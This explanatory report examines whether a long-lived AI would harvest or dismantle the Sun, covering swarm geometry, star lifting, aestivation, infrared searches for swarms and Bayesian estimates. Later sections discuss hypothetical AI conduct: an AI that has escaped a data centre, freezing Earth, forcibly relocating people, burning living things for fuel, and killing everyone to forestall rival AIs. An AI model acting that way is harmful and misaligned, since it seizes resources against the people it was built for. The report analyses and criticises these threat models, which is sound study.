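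The Sun is really a disc about 109 times as wide as Earth. For full daylight, someone anywhere on the sunlit side must be able to see all of it, so the gap has to include every straight line from the Sun's disc to Earth. At Mercury's distance, which is 0.387 of the way to Earth, its radius is a weighted average of the two bodies' radii:

gap radius = 0.613 × (Sun's radius) + 0.387 × (Earth's radius) ≈ 4.3×10^8 m

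moving gap = (4.3×10^8 / (2 × 5.79×10^10))² ≈ 1.4×10^-5 of the sphere

fixed band = 4.3×10^8 / 5.79×10^10 ≈ 0.7 percent of the sphere

The moving gap is about 30,000 times larger than it would be if the Sun were a point, but it still takes up only 1/73,000 of the sphere. A smaller gap would leave Earth in a permanent partial eclipse.

A fixed band wouldn't have to follow Earth around, but orbiting collectors couldn't stay out of it. The Sun lies in the plane of Earth's orbit, so every orbit around the Sun must cross that plane. Hovering collectors could stay out of the band, but they would have to weigh less than a gram per square metre, and Armstrong and Sandberg's mirrors are nearly 5,000 times too heavy.

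Collectors closer to the Sun orbit faster than Earth, so a gap left in the swarm to let sunlight through to Earth wouldn't naturally keep pace with the planet, according to the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*. A collector at Mercury's distance orbits the Sun every 88 days and would repeatedly pass through the sunlight headed for Earth.

The collectors could cross the gap, though, if they turned edge-on to the Sun, because a thin mirror in that position would block almost no light. A collector orbiting in the same plane as Earth would enter the gap about once every 116 days and take around six and a half hours to cross (arithmetic). Collectors on tilted orbits would make shorter or less frequent crossings. Averaged over the swarm, the lost light would be about the same one part in 73,000 of the Sun's output, or 5×10^21 watts. That is 260 million times humanity's present energy use, but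 the swarm would keep more than 99.998 percent of the Sun's light.

The swarm could avoid most of that loss. The light that passes through the gap spreads out, and only about one part in 30,000 of it hits Earth. More collectors beyond Earth's orbit could catch the rest. They would have to be far from Earth, because collectors that caught the light right beside it and radiated evenly could add tens of watts per square metre to the heat reaching Earth. At the distance of Mars, they would add only a few hundredths of a watt per square metre. The swarm would then have to give up only the one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light that lands on Earth.

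## Why might a long-lived AI dim or dismantle the Sun?

A long-lived AI might dim or dismantle the Sun to save hydrogen that it expected to need as fuel in a trillion years. The Sun is burning that hydrogen now and sending nearly all of the energy into interstellar space. A swarm of collectors would not slow the burning, but this would not matter to an AI that only wanted power this century.

### Fuel that burns whether or not anyone needs it

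The Sun's mass is 2×10^30 kilograms, about 70 percent of it hydrogen. Fusing all of that hydrogen would release:

1.4×10^30 kg × 6.3×10^14 J/kg ≈ 9×10^44 J

In one year the Sun gives off 1.2×10^34 joules, or about 1.4 parts in 10^11 of the energy it would release by fusing all its remaining hydrogen. At that rate the hydrogen would last more than 70 billion years, but much of it will never fuse, because fusion happens in the core and the gas there hardly mixes with the layers above. In the five billion years or so before the core runs out of hydrogen, the Sun will burn about 7 percent of what remains, or somewhat more because it is slowly getting brighter. It will then swell into a red giant, burn several times as much in a much shorter time, and blow nearly half its mass into space.

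The Sun emits only a tiny share of the stock each year, but that energy would run the one-gigawatt waste store for about 4×10^17 years (arithmetic). A complete swarm could catch the light, but the AI would have to use the energy as it arrived or store 10^34 joules every year. Unburned hydrogen outside a star's core already stores energy well.

Only an extremely patient agent has this reason to save fuel. If an AI uses energy as fast as the Sun now supplies it, a kilogram of hydrogen saved today helps only after the rest of the fuel has run out, more than 70 billion years from now. At a discount rate of one part in a billion per year, a benefit that far away is worth less than 10^-30 times as much as the same benefit today. A less patient AI would want more power now, and dimming the Sun would reduce the power available to it.

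### Lifting matter off the Sun

David Criswell popularised star lifting, the removal of gas from a star, in 1985. The Sun already loses a little gas as the solar wind, and most proposals would speed up that loss. Machines near the Sun would heat patches of its surface with lasers or other beams so that more gas escaped. Strong magnetic fields would then steer the gas into jets, where other machines could cool and collect it. The physicist Matthew Caplan has designed an engine for moving the Sun through the galaxy that would need a supply of this gas. Centauri Dreams' *Moving a Civilization* (2026) explains that a Dyson swarm would power the lifting, though the swarm, the engine and the lifting machines are all still only proposals.

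The least energy needed to lift a kilogram from the Sun's surface to a great distance depends on the Sun's mass M, its radius R and the gravitational constant G:

GM/R ≈ 1.9×10^11 J per kg

Fusing a kilogram of hydrogen releases about 3,000 times the energy needed to lift it from the Sun. Only about 70 percent of the lifted gas is hydrogen, so the ratio is closer to 2,300. *Lazarus Stars* (Scoggins and Kipping, 2022) cites a more detailed estimate by Gregory Matloff that puts the energy needed for lifting about 100 times higher. Even then, the fuel would return more than 20 times the energy used to lift it.

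That comparison assumes the AI can burn the hydrogen it collects. Experimental fusion reactors on Earth use rare, heavy forms of hydrogen. Ordinary hydrogen fuses so slowly that a cubic metre of the Sun's core produces less than 300 watts, and nobody knows how to build a reactor of manageable size that burns it. An AI that couldn't solve this problem might have to put the gas into smaller stars, which would burn it slowly without machinery.

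### A lighter, dimmer Sun

Removing mass also slows the burning of what is left. A lighter star has less weight pressing on its core, so the core is cooler and fusion is slower. For many stars, the light output L rises roughly as the mass M to the power 3.5. The lifetime is proportional to the fuel divided by the rate of burning, or M/L. Halving the mass then gives:

output = 0.5^3.5 ≈ 0.09, or about 11 times dimmer

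lifetime = 0.5 / 0.09 ≈ 5.7 times longer

SC2_Alexandros uses this calculation in a LessWrong post that compares the Sun to an oil reserve. The post gives the formula for stars 2 to 20 times as massive as the Sun, which excludes the Sun itself. For stars closer to the Sun's mass, the exponent is nearer 4, which would make a Sun of half the mass 16 times dimmer. The post also proposes dimming the Sun to between 1 and 10 percent of its present output to make it last 10 to 100 times as long. Applying the post's formula gives 5 to 27 times as long.

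A larger problem is that the formula describes stars that formed with the lower mass. The Sun is 4.6 billion years old, and its core has already turned much of its hydrogen into helium. Removing gas from the surface leaves that helium in the core.

Scoggins and Kipping used a computer model of stellar evolution to estimate how much removing mass from a star would extend its life. They removed just enough to keep the light reaching a planet constant as the star aged. For a star like the Sun, this required removing about 5×10^19 kilograms a year, or a twentieth of the mass of the largest asteroid, Ceres. The star's main hydrogen-burning life grew by three billion years if the gas stayed inside the planet's orbit, and by two billion if it left the system. The removal began when the modeled star was two billion years old, so the Sun, which is already older than that, would probably gain less.

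Lifting gas at that rate would take a little under a thousandth of the Sun's output at the minimum energy, and about 8 percent at Matloff's figure. These are this report's calculations, and the paper's own rounded figures are several times lower.

An earlier version of the paper estimated a larger gain, of six to ten billion extra years if lifting started today. It predicted the star's future by moving between the histories of natural stars of different masses, which left out most of the effect of the old core. The revised figures suggest that moderate lifting would increase the stock of stored hydrogen much more than it would extend the Sun's life.

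Lifting most of the Sun's mass could do both. In a star below about a third of the Sun's mass, gas circulates throughout and carries fresh hydrogen to the core. In the first version of their paper, Scoggins and Kipping considered cutting the Sun down to a red dwarf with a tenth of its present mass, which might shine for about five trillion years. If machines fed the lifted hydrogen back in and removed the heavier products, the star could last about 50 trillion years. They admit that capturing the energy and storing the gas would take "a leap of the imagination". At the lifting rate they suggest for this plan, removing nine tenths of the Sun would take about nine billion years (our calculation).

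Earth's sunlight would also depend on where the gas went. If the gas slowly left the solar system, the Sun's gravity would weaken and Earth's orbit would widen. Halving the Sun's mass this way would double Earth's distance from it and cut the light per square metre by another factor of four, leaving Earth with about 1/45 of its present sunlight. If the AI kept the gas evenly spread around the Sun, inside Earth's orbit, the orbit would stay the same and Earth would get about 1/11 of its present sunlight.

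### Eating the Sun for its matter

In *On Eating the Sun* (January 2025), Jessica Taylor, a former research fellow at MIRI, argues that a superintelligence would want the Sun's matter to build computers, as well as for fuel. Reversible computing can greatly reduce the energy a computer uses, but the computer still has to be made of matter. Taylor cites the physicist Seth Lloyd's calculation that a one-kilogram computer's maximum speed depends on its total energy, nearly all of which is in its mass (E = mc²). The Sun holds the vast majority of the mass within four light-years of Earth. Taylor thinks an AI, or several competing ones, will probably turn at least half of the Sun's mass into machines and fuel within 10,000 years.

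Lloyd's limit is a weak guide to what a builder would need, because a machine that reached it would have to use all its mass-energy for computing and would be more like a ball of extremely hot plasma than a chip. Practical computers need silicon and metals. The Sun is almost entirely hydrogen and helium, but it is so large that its heavier elements have about 4,000 times the mass of Earth (arithmetic). An AI would have a reason to extract them if it wanted as much computing as possible, but not if its goal were to guard nuclear waste.

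Some of the commenters under the essay attacked the timetable. One pointed out that pulling the Sun apart against its own gravity would take about 20 million years of its output. That figure suits a ball of uniform density. The Sun is much denser in the middle, and a better approximation is:

1.5 × GM²/R ≈ 5.7×10^41 J

This is about 48 million years of the Sun's output. The heat already in the gas would supply half, leaving about 24 million years. The table shows the calculated times for lifting smaller amounts using all of the Sun's light. These times ignore the Sun's dimming, which would make the one in the last row longer.

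| Share of the Sun lifted | At the minimum energy | At Matloff's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent (about the mass of Jupiter) | 32,000 years | 3.2 million years |
| 1 percent | 320,000 years | 32 million years |
| 50 percent | 16 million years | 1.6 billion years |

Sunlight alone therefore can't do what Taylor predicts within 10,000 years. Lifting even Jupiter's mass of material from the Sun would take more than three times that long. In reply to the 20-million-year estimate, someone wrote that a superintelligence would have enough new technology to find a way within 10,000 years. Another commenter objected that the whole essay depends on AI consuming the Sun about a million times faster than fusion does, and that Taylor barely argues for this. Someone replied that the AI would reshape the Sun's matter into machines and wouldn't have to use up its energy. But the AI would still have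 to lift the matter first, which takes the energy counted in the table.

The most plausible way to power the lifting would be to fuse part of the lifted hydrogen in reactors. Fusing less than a thousandth of the Sun's hydrogen would release enough energy to take the whole Sun apart, but releasing it quickly enough would be difficult. Lifting half the Sun in 10,000 years would take about 1,600 times the Sun's present power output. Even if each 100-gigawatt reactor weighed only 1,000 tonnes, which would be very light, the reactors would together weigh about as much as Earth. If heat equal to a tenth of the lifting power escaped evenly in all directions, Earth would receive about 160 times the energy it now gets from the Sun (arithmetic), and would burn long before the loss of sunlight mattered.

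Commenters also suggested spinning the Sun faster until it threw off gas. Spinning it faster would itself take energy, so this changes how the gas is removed without reducing the energy needed.

Others objected that people wouldn't want the Sun dimmed or dismantled. One commenter argued that most people will want to go on living on Earth in their own bodies, and that a government with any respect for their rights would leave the Sun alone. This commenter also thought that 0.1 percent of the Sun, or another star, would support a huge industry without affecting anyone on Earth. Another commenter defended the idea, arguing that machines made from the Sun could later be turned back into a star, whereas burned hydrogen is gone for good.

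However, the loss from waiting is very small. In 10,000 years the Sun burns about one part in seven million of its fusion energy. Over the 16 million years in the table, it would burn about 0.02 percent. An AI that only wanted to save fuel could spend a million years making arrangements for Earth first and lose very little of it. It would need another reason to hurry, such as a race with rivals or the galaxies that drift out of reach during a delay.

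### Waiting for a colder universe

An AI that cared about computing might do best to save its energy for a very long time. Sandberg and colleagues call this strategy aestivation, which means sleeping through a hot season. The minimum energy needed to erase a bit, called the Landauer limit, falls with temperature, and the universe is cooling as it expands. They calculate that in about 1.4 trillion years the universe will be close to its final temperature, and that each joule could then erase about 10^30 times as many bits as it can now. At that rate, the mass-energy of Earth alone could power more computing than the mass-energy of the whole observable universe could today.

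They expect the practical gain to be smaller. Below about 10^-8 K, quantum effects would cause more errors than heat does, and further cooling would not reduce those errors. Space will reach that temperature in around 270 billion years, when a joule will support about 300 million times as much computation as it does now (arithmetic).

Even this strategy requires great patience. Over those 270 billion years, the value of a joule grows by only about 7 parts in 10^11 a year. Waiting is worthwhile only if the agent's discount rate and its yearly risk of losing the energy add up to less than that. Sandberg and colleagues suggest that an agent that could switch itself off might count only the time it experienced, so the wait would seem to take no time. Switching off would not reduce the risk of theft or accident, so they expect such an agent to leave machines on guard.

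The paper concludes that an aestivating AI may have little reason to put out the Sun at once. A star turns only about 0.07 percent of its mass into energy over its main lifetime. If an AI could eventually convert matter into energy completely, for example with the help of black holes, the helium left over from fusion would be almost as good a fuel as the hydrogen, so the AI could let the stars burn while it slept. An AI that could use only fusion would have to intervene, because the Sun's hydrogen won't last 270 billion years.

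Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reject the case for waiting. Erasing bits moves disorder out of a computer's memory, and Sandberg and colleagues assumed that this disorder has to go into the background radiation of space. Bennett and his co-authors point out that it can go into anything that isn't yet as disordered as it could be. For example, an engine running between a hot block and a cold block can power the erasures and put the disorder into the cold block until both are at the same temperature. The number of bits it can erase depends on the initial temperature difference between the blocks, not on the temperature of space, so the AI gains nothing by waiting.

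Waiting does help once everything within reach has come to a single temperature and only the difference from the cooling sky is left. Their formula for the number of bits a store of heat at temperature T_R can then erase against a sky at temperature T is proportional to:

T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T)

Suppose the store and the sky start at the same temperature, and the sky cools to an eighth of it. An agent that waits until the cooling is over before running its engine gets 8 − 1 − ln 8, or about 4.9 units. An agent that runs its engine each time the sky's temperature halves gets about 0.3 units three times, or 0.9 in all. An agent that runs its engine continuously gets nothing. According to Bennett and colleagues, though, this situation arises only after an AI has taken control of all the matter it can reach and used it up.

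The correction by Bennett and his co-authors removes an AI's reason to sleep but gives it more reason to take control of the Sun, because a star shining into cold space is an enormous unused difference in temperature. They add that the cooling sky makes even inert matter worth having, since an AI could build it into containers that trap some of the background radiation for later use.

### Would an AI told to preserve humanity freeze Earth?

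The Sun will destroy Earth in about five billion years, and SC2_Alexandros argues that even an AI told to preserve humanity would dim the Sun long before then to save fuel. This would freeze Earth, so the AI would have to move people into artificial habitats by force, replace them with descendants that used less energy, or limit their numbers and freedom.

The post's opening step is sound, but the danger comes sooner than it says. The brightening Sun will boil off Earth's oceans in about a billion years, according to Scientific American's *What Will We Do When the Sun Gets Too Hot*. An AI looking after humanity would have to respond. But the star lifting that Scoggins and Kipping modelled is meant to keep a planet's sunlight constant, so it would protect life there. They also estimate that moving Earth outward by steering asteroids past it would take about a ten-millionth of the energy, though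 this would not extend the Sun's life.

If the AI went further and halved the Sun's mass, keeping the removed gas inside Earth's orbit, the Sun would be 11 times dimmer but would still give off about 200 million times as much light as Earth receives today. Mirrors near Earth with about ten times the area of Earth's disc could replace the sunlight Earth lost, using only about five billionths of the dimmed Sun's light.

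The AI could even put the Sun out and light Earth with lamps. With perfectly efficient equipment, the hydrogen needed to replace all of Earth's sunlight would be:

1.7×10^17 W / 6.3×10^14 J per kg ≈ 270 kg per second

270 kg per second × 1.6×10^17 seconds ≈ 4×10^19 kg over five billion years

That is about 2×10^-11 of the Sun's mass. The Sun burns that much in a little over two years, and star lifting at the rate Scoggins and Kipping describe would collect it in just over a year. If the lamps and reactors wasted 99 percent of the energy, the share would rise to 2×10^-9. The AI wouldn't need to burn ordinary hydrogen, because Jupiter contains enough deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fusion experiments already use, to light Earth for several hundred times as long (arithmetic).

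A commenter on Taylor's essay made much the same point, that a replica of the Sun for Earth would use less than a billionth of the real one's light. An AI that wanted the living Earth to last as long as possible could therefore dim the Sun to save its fuel and still keep the planet lit and warm. If fused at 270 kilograms a second, the Sun's hydrogen would last for about 1.6×10^20 years.

SC2_Alexandros also exaggerates how much difference people's energy use would make. The post puts humanity's consumption at about 10^13 watts and claims that, over cosmic time, this could amount to destroying the computing potential of entire star systems. At that rate, people would need almost 3×10^24 years to use up the fusion energy of one Sun. SC2_Alexandros also claims that a drift of one part in 10^15 a year would change the AI's goals almost completely over a trillion years, but the total change would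 be about a tenth of a percent. If goals did drift as much as the post claims, nobody could predict that the AI would still be trying to save hydrogen.

Artificial light would have its own dangers. The equipment would have to supply about 8,500 times humanity's present energy use, keep its waste heat away from Earth and be running before the Sun faded. If the equipment failed, the surface would begin to freeze within weeks. Plants might also need light of the right colour. Centauri Dreams describes a proposal by Taube and Seifritz to merge about 20 giant planets into a small red star. Earth would have to circle this star every 25 days to get as much light as it does now. Taube and Seifritz left open whether photosynthesis would work well enough under red light.

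The post's conclusion does hold if the AI's instruction is instead to maximize the total number of human life-years, wherever people live. Lighting the whole Earth takes about 21 million watts for each of its eight billion inhabitants. If a person in an artificial habitat needed 10,000 watts, including the energy to grow food, the same power would support about 2,000 times as many people. The AI would then have a reason to abandon Earth no matter how much hydrogen the Sun had left.

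## Have astronomers found any star being harvested?

No, astronomers haven't confirmed a Dyson swarm, though they have searched about 100,000 galaxies and millions of nearby stars for them. Many stars are billions of years older than the Sun, so if long-lived technological systems usually harvest stars, some could have started long before humans existed.

### What a harvested star would look like

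A swarm radiates nearly all the energy it captures as waste heat, at a temperature that depends on how far the collectors are from the star. For a complete swarm at distance d from a star with output L, radiating only outward:

T = (L / 4πσd²)^(1/4)

Here σ is 5.67×10^-8, the constant that links a surface's temperature to the heat it radiates. At Earth's distance from the Sun, each square metre would have to shed about 1,360 watts:

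T = (1,360 / 5.67×10^-8)^(1/4) ≈ 394 K

An object at 394 K glows most strongly in infrared, at a wavelength of about 7.4 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre). Sunlight peaks at about 0.5 micrometres. From outside a complete swarm, the Sun would disappear in visible light, but the swarm would emit the same total power in infrared. A partial swarm would leave a dimmer star with extra infrared. Collectors 15 times as far out would be at about 100 K and would glow at longer wavelengths.

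Dust causes most of the false alarms, because it also absorbs starlight and gives off infrared. *Dyson spheres on H-R diagram* (2026) suggests checking the spectrum in detail, since a swarm's spectrum should be smooth, without the marks that silicate dust leaves.

### Searches of whole galaxies

A civilisation that could harvest one star could probably reach others. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. III* (Griffith, Wright and colleagues, 2015) points out that humanity would need about 10^17 times as many solar panels to surround the Sun, while its farthest probes would need to go only a few thousand times as far to reach the nearest star. The paper builds on Michael Hart's 1975 argument that a spacefaring species would fill its galaxy quickly. At 1 percent of the speed of light, crossing 100,000 light-years takes 10 million years, about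 a thousandth of a typical galaxy's age. Most galaxies should therefore have either no spacefaring civilisation or one that has spread throughout.

Griffith and colleagues used data from WISE, a NASA space telescope that mapped the whole sky in infrared. Among roughly 100,000 galaxies, they found none that turned more than 85 percent of its starlight into infrared waste heat. Fifty emitted enough infrared that they could have been turning more than half of their starlight into waste heat, but these were presumably dusty galaxies forming many stars. The search could easily have missed a civilisation using a tenth of its galaxy's light.

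Two searches in 2026 set tighter limits. In *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies*, Huang, Tao and Zhang (2026) treated all the longer-wavelength infrared from each of 19,617 galaxies as possible waste heat to calculate the most a swarm could be producing. They conclude that at most about 0.016 percent of nearby galaxies, or one in 6,200, could be turning starlight equal to 21 percent or more of the Milky Way's output into heat at 300 K. The limit comes from the chance of finding no harvested galaxies among N, which is about e^(−fN) if a fraction f of galaxies are harvested, and falls to 5 percent when f is 3/N.

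In *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V*, Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026) object that Huang and colleagues discarded galaxies whose colours suggested intense star formation or an active black hole, and so might have discarded a galaxy whose stars were being harvested. Curtis and colleagues searched only 129 galaxies but modelled the stars, dust and black hole in each, using brightness measurements at 24 wavelengths. To test the method, they added artificial swarms to the data and found that, in galaxies with little star formation, they could detect swarms that used as little as 4 to 5 percent of the starlight. They could explain the light from every real galaxy without a swarm. Because the sample was so small, they could conclude only that fewer than 2.6 percent of galaxies have swarms using a quarter of their starlight.

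All these searches would miss very cold swarms. Curtis and colleagues describe an earlier search by Brian Lacki for galaxies enclosed so completely that they radiated just above the temperature of empty space. He found none among roughly three million. He later pointed out that a galaxy's brightest stars produce most of its light, while dim stars last far longer. A patient civilisation might harvest only the dim stars, which would change the galaxy's total light much less.

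### Seven candidate stars

Searches of individual stars can detect a single swarm. *Project Hephaistos* (Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues, 2024) started with about five million stars within 1,000 light-years, of which about 320,000 had usable WISE measurements at 12 and 22 micrometres. The researchers compared these with 220,745 models of stars inside partial swarms. The modelled swarms had temperatures of 100 to 700 K and covered about a tenth of the star's sky or more. Around 11,000 stars matched a model reasonably well. Seven remained after the team removed stars that were in dusty clouds or had weak signals or blurred images.

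All seven were red dwarfs, which are small, dim stars. *Project Hephaistos* (Korn, Suazo and colleagues, 2026) found that they looked like ordinary adult stars apart from their infrared light, so a disc of dust left over from their formation was a less likely explanation. The swarms that best fit the data would have covered 7 to 17 percent of the sky around each star.

WISE's images were too blurred to show whether the infrared came from the stars. The telescope couldn't separate objects closer together than about 6 arcseconds at a wavelength of 12 micrometres, or 12 arcseconds at 22 micrometres (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). In *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026) note that radio surveys had already found radio sources near three of the seven stars. Red dwarfs rarely give off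 steady radio waves that strong, but galaxies with active black holes often do. Sharper radio observations, published in 2025, placed the source near candidate G more than five arcseconds from the star.

Ren and colleagues then checked the other six candidates, along with three weaker ones, by comparing the stars' positions with the centres of the infrared glow. Candidate D showed no obvious problem. But *Project Hephaistos* (Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the James Webb Space Telescope (JWST) observed D and E, it found a galaxy about one arcsecond from each star that produced the extra infrared. A swarm at the estimated temperature would have been less than about 0.01 arcseconds across, so its glow would have come from the star's position.

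| Candidate | Evidence | Likely source of the infrared |
|---|---|---|
| A | Radio source overlapping the star | Probably a background galaxy |
| B | Infrared and radio both centred to one side of the star | Background galaxy |
| C | Faint object 3.6 arcseconds away, where the infrared is centred | Background galaxy |
| D and E | JWST images and spectra | Background galaxies |
| F | Slight shift in the star's apparent position | Unclear |
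| G | Sharp radio observations | Background galaxy |

Suazo and colleagues had considered this kind of coincidence and thought it would explain only a few candidates. By their figures, about 1.2 in every 100,000 stars have a suitable galaxy within 3.25 arcseconds. They applied that rate to 200,000 stars that were bright enough at the longer wavelengths, which gives two or three coincidences. Zackrisson and colleagues point out that a background galaxy can make a faint star seem bright enough to enter that group. Applying the same rate to all five million stars gives about 60 coincidences, though other checks would have removed many of them.

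### Why might there be nothing to see?

The simplest explanation is that nobody has built a swarm within range. Life, intelligence or technology may be extremely rare, or technological societies may destroy themselves early. An AI that kills its makers to get more energy is a poor explanation, because it would then be free to harvest stars itself.

The builders may also be too far away, or have started too recently, for us to see their work yet. The galaxies in Huang and colleagues' sample are typically about 270 million light-years away, so we see them as they were about 270 million years ago. The delay matters much less for the Hephaistos stars, whose light took at most about 1,000 years to arrive.

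The economist Robin Hanson and his co-authors developed this idea in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021). In their model, some civilisations expand at a steady speed, visibly change the space they occupy, and prevent new civilisations from appearing there. The chance that such a civilisation has arisen somewhere grows as a power of time, because life must first pass through several unlikely steps. They estimate the number of steps from Earth's history, the rate at which these civilisations appear by assuming that humanity arrived at a typical time, and the speed of expansion from the fact that we don't see any. They conclude that expanding civilisations may already control 40 to 50 percent of the universe's volume, and that we might meet one in 200 million to two billion years.

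We could miss something that large if it expands at close to the speed of light, because its light would reach us only shortly before it did. If a civilisation expands at a fraction v of the speed of light, we can see it coming for only a fraction 1 − v of its frontier's journey to us (ignoring the expansion of the universe). That is half the journey at half the speed of light, and a tenth at 90 percent. The model also implies that life can evolve naturally only outside the occupied regions, so we should expect nearby stars to be untouched even if harvesting is common elsewhere. But its estimates depend on treating humanity as typical and on guesses about how many unlikely steps life needed.

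Advanced systems might also become small or quiet. In *The Transcension Hypothesis* (2012), the futurist John Smart argues that civilisations turn inward as they advance, building denser and more efficient computers until they live in something like a black hole. In *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI* (2006), Milan Ćirković and Robert Bradbury argue that machine civilisations would move to the cold outer parts of the galaxy, where computers can shed heat more easily. Advanced civilisations could also be asleep, as the aestivation hypothesis proposes.

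The outer galaxy would help mainly systems that run on little power far from any star. A swarm around a star there would be as warm as one nearer the galactic center, because its temperature depends on its own star. To cool to 50 K, a complete swarm around a Sun-like star would have to be 62 times as far out as Earth is from the Sun, with about 3,800 times the area of a swarm at Earth's distance (arithmetic). An efficient system might also still use a lot of energy, since one designed to compute as much as possible could use the savings to compute more.

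Explanations of this kind also have to apply to almost every civilisation. If 100 civilisations were in range and each had a 95 percent chance of staying quiet, the chance that all of them stayed quiet would be only 0.6 percent.

Finally, long-lived systems may not harvest stars. Their goals may take only a limited amount of energy to satisfy, self-copying factories may be harder to build than Armstrong and Sandberg assume, or swarms of collectors may not last. The AI guarding a nuclear waste store on one gigawatt could run for billions of years without any of these searches detecting it. A swarm that caught a tenth of a Sun-like star's light would collect about 40 quadrillion times as much power.

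### How much does this tell us about an AI built here?

Only the last two kinds of explanation, about what advanced systems want or can build, give us a reason to doubt that an AI from Earth would harvest the Sun. If nobody else is out there, we can't infer anything about what an AI would do from our failure to find harvested stars.

Bayes' rule shows how much this matters. Suppose we begin with even odds between two claims. One is that long-lived technological systems usually harvest stars, with a 90 percent chance for each system. The other is that they rarely do, with a 1 percent chance. Let q be the chance that one such system existed where the searches could have seen its swarm. The chances of seeing nothing are then:

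if they usually harvest: 1 − 0.9q

if they rarely harvest: 1 − 0.01q

If q is 10 percent, these are 0.91 and 0.999. Seeing nothing then multiplies the odds of the first claim by about 0.91 (0.91/0.999), which lowers its probability from 50 to 47.7 percent.

An AI built on Earth might also behave differently from systems elsewhere. Suppose it has a 50 percent chance of harvesting the Sun if such systems usually harvest stars, and a 20 percent chance if they rarely do. If both cases are equally likely before anyone looks at the sky, its overall chance is 35 percent. These inputs are all illustrative. The table shows the results calculated for a search that finds nothing.

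| Chance that a system was there to see (q) | Such systems usually harvest stars (50 percent before) | An AI built here would (35 percent before) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 49.8 percent | 34.9 percent |
| 10 percent | 47.7 percent | 34.3 percent |
| 50 percent | 35.6 percent | 30.7 percent |
| 90 percent | 16.1 percent | 24.8 percent |

The evidence would be much stronger if long-lived systems were common. With ten in view, the chance that none had harvested a star would be one in ten billion under the first claim and about 90 percent under the second. Nobody knows how common they are. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord argue that we know so little about the origin of life and intelligence that there is a substantial chance we are alone in the observable universe. If they are right, q could be small even for a search of every galaxy.

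We would learn much more from a confirmed swarm than we do from finding none. In the same model, finding one multiplies the odds of the first claim by 0.9/0.01, or 90, whatever the value of q. That would raise the claim's probability from 50 percent to about 99 percent, and the chance for an AI built here from 35 percent to about 50. It would also show that building a swarm is possible.

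## Would an AI indifferent to people leave Earth its sunlight?

Step 6 of the argument includes the claim that the AI wouldn't care enough about people to leave them the energy they need. An indifferent AI would take Earth's sunlight if leaving it meant giving up anything at all, and if nobody could compensate the AI or force it to leave the sunlight alone.

Yudkowsky and Soares broadly agree on that with Paul Christiano and Ryan Greenblatt, two of their best-known critics. They disagree about how likely a superintelligence is to be completely indifferent. This matters because sparing people would take so little of a powerful AI's resources that even very slight concern for them might lead it to do so.

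### Seventy-seven dollars

Yudkowsky wrote *The Sun is big* in 2024 to answer effective accelerationists, who want AI development to go faster. Many of them claimed that superintelligences would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. Yudkowsky compares Earth's share of the Sun's light to $77 of the $170 billion belonging to Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, and argues that Arnault won't send you $77 just because he would never miss it.

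For someone with $100,000 in savings, the same share is less than a hundredth of a cent. People often turn down requests that small. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* points out that hardly anyone puts out sugar for the nearest anthill, though it would cost next to nothing.

An AI that leaves a gap in its swarm has slightly less energy for everything else it wants. Letting sunlight reach Earth is a reason to leave the gap only if the AI values something on Earth that needs light.

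Yudkowsky uses the analogy only to refute the claim that the solar system's size would protect us from an AI that didn't care about us. He isn't saying that Arnault never does any good, and he grants that Arnault could spend $77 on a cookie if he wanted to. Whether Arnault spends the money depends almost entirely on whether he wants to. The analogy doesn't show that an AI would want all the sunlight, could take it, or wouldn't care about people. Yudkowsky argues for those claims separately, and also argues that trade wouldn't save us.

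He adds that if an AI did care, we wouldn't need a large solar system, because a small part of the sunlight falling on Earth could keep everyone alive. That is true of an AI that cares a lot. For one that cares only slightly, the size of the solar system matters because it determines what share of its energy the AI would have to give up to keep the living planet as it is. An AI confined to Earth would have to give up nearly all its sunlight, while an AI with the whole Sun would give up almost none, so a little caring is more likely to be enough.

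Yudkowsky also considers random generosity. If Arnault gave $77 to one thing after another, he would run out of money after about 2.2 billion gifts, and there are far more possible recipients than that. But an AI is more likely to have preferences about people, though not necessarily kind ones, than about some arbitrary object. People would have built it, and they appear throughout the data that developers train it on.

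### Fuel and rivals

In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Soares gives further reasons for an indifferent AI to take what we depend on. One, which also appears in his paper with Benson-Tilsen, is that it could burn living things for fuel as well as harvest the Sun.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares use a figure of 10^8 joules per square metre for the energy in living things, which gives about 1.5×10^22 joules for all life on land (arithmetic). An AI using the Sun's whole output would use that up in 40 microseconds, while an industry the size of today's world economy could run on it for more than 20 years. Forests are therefore a tempting fuel mainly for an AI that hasn't yet left Earth, and the same is true of the oceans as cooling water.

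Soares also argues that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might threaten the first even if people themselves did not. He thinks killing everyone would be easier for the AI than monitoring everyone closely enough to stop them, especially since they would try to evade the monitoring.

A commenter on his post disagreed, saying that an AI would have enough resources to assign several superintelligent guards to every living person. If the guards used ten times as much power as people's bodies do, they would need 8×10^12 watts, or about one part in 50 trillion of the Sun's output (arithmetic). But that is 40 percent of the world's present energy use. An AI that had just escaped from a data centre couldn't supply that much power, so the danger from this motive is greatest early on.

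Soares compares people to horses, whose numbers fell sharply after the car arrived. The horses that remain are mostly there because some people like having them around. He expects an AI to keep people only if it likes having them around more than anything it could make from the same materials.

### How many galaxies does a delay cost?

An AI with long-term plans could replace lost sunlight with energy from other stars. But delay would permanently put some galaxies out of its reach, because space is expanding. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that light leaving today could only ever reach galaxies that are now within 16.5 billion light-years. About 20 billion galaxies lie within that distance.

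A beam that leaves a year later falls one light-year short, if we measure by how far apart the galaxies are today. The volume of a sphere depends on the cube of its radius, so the share of galaxies lost is three times the share of the radius lost:

share lost per year ≈ 3 × 1 / (16.5×10^9) ≈ 1.8×10^-10

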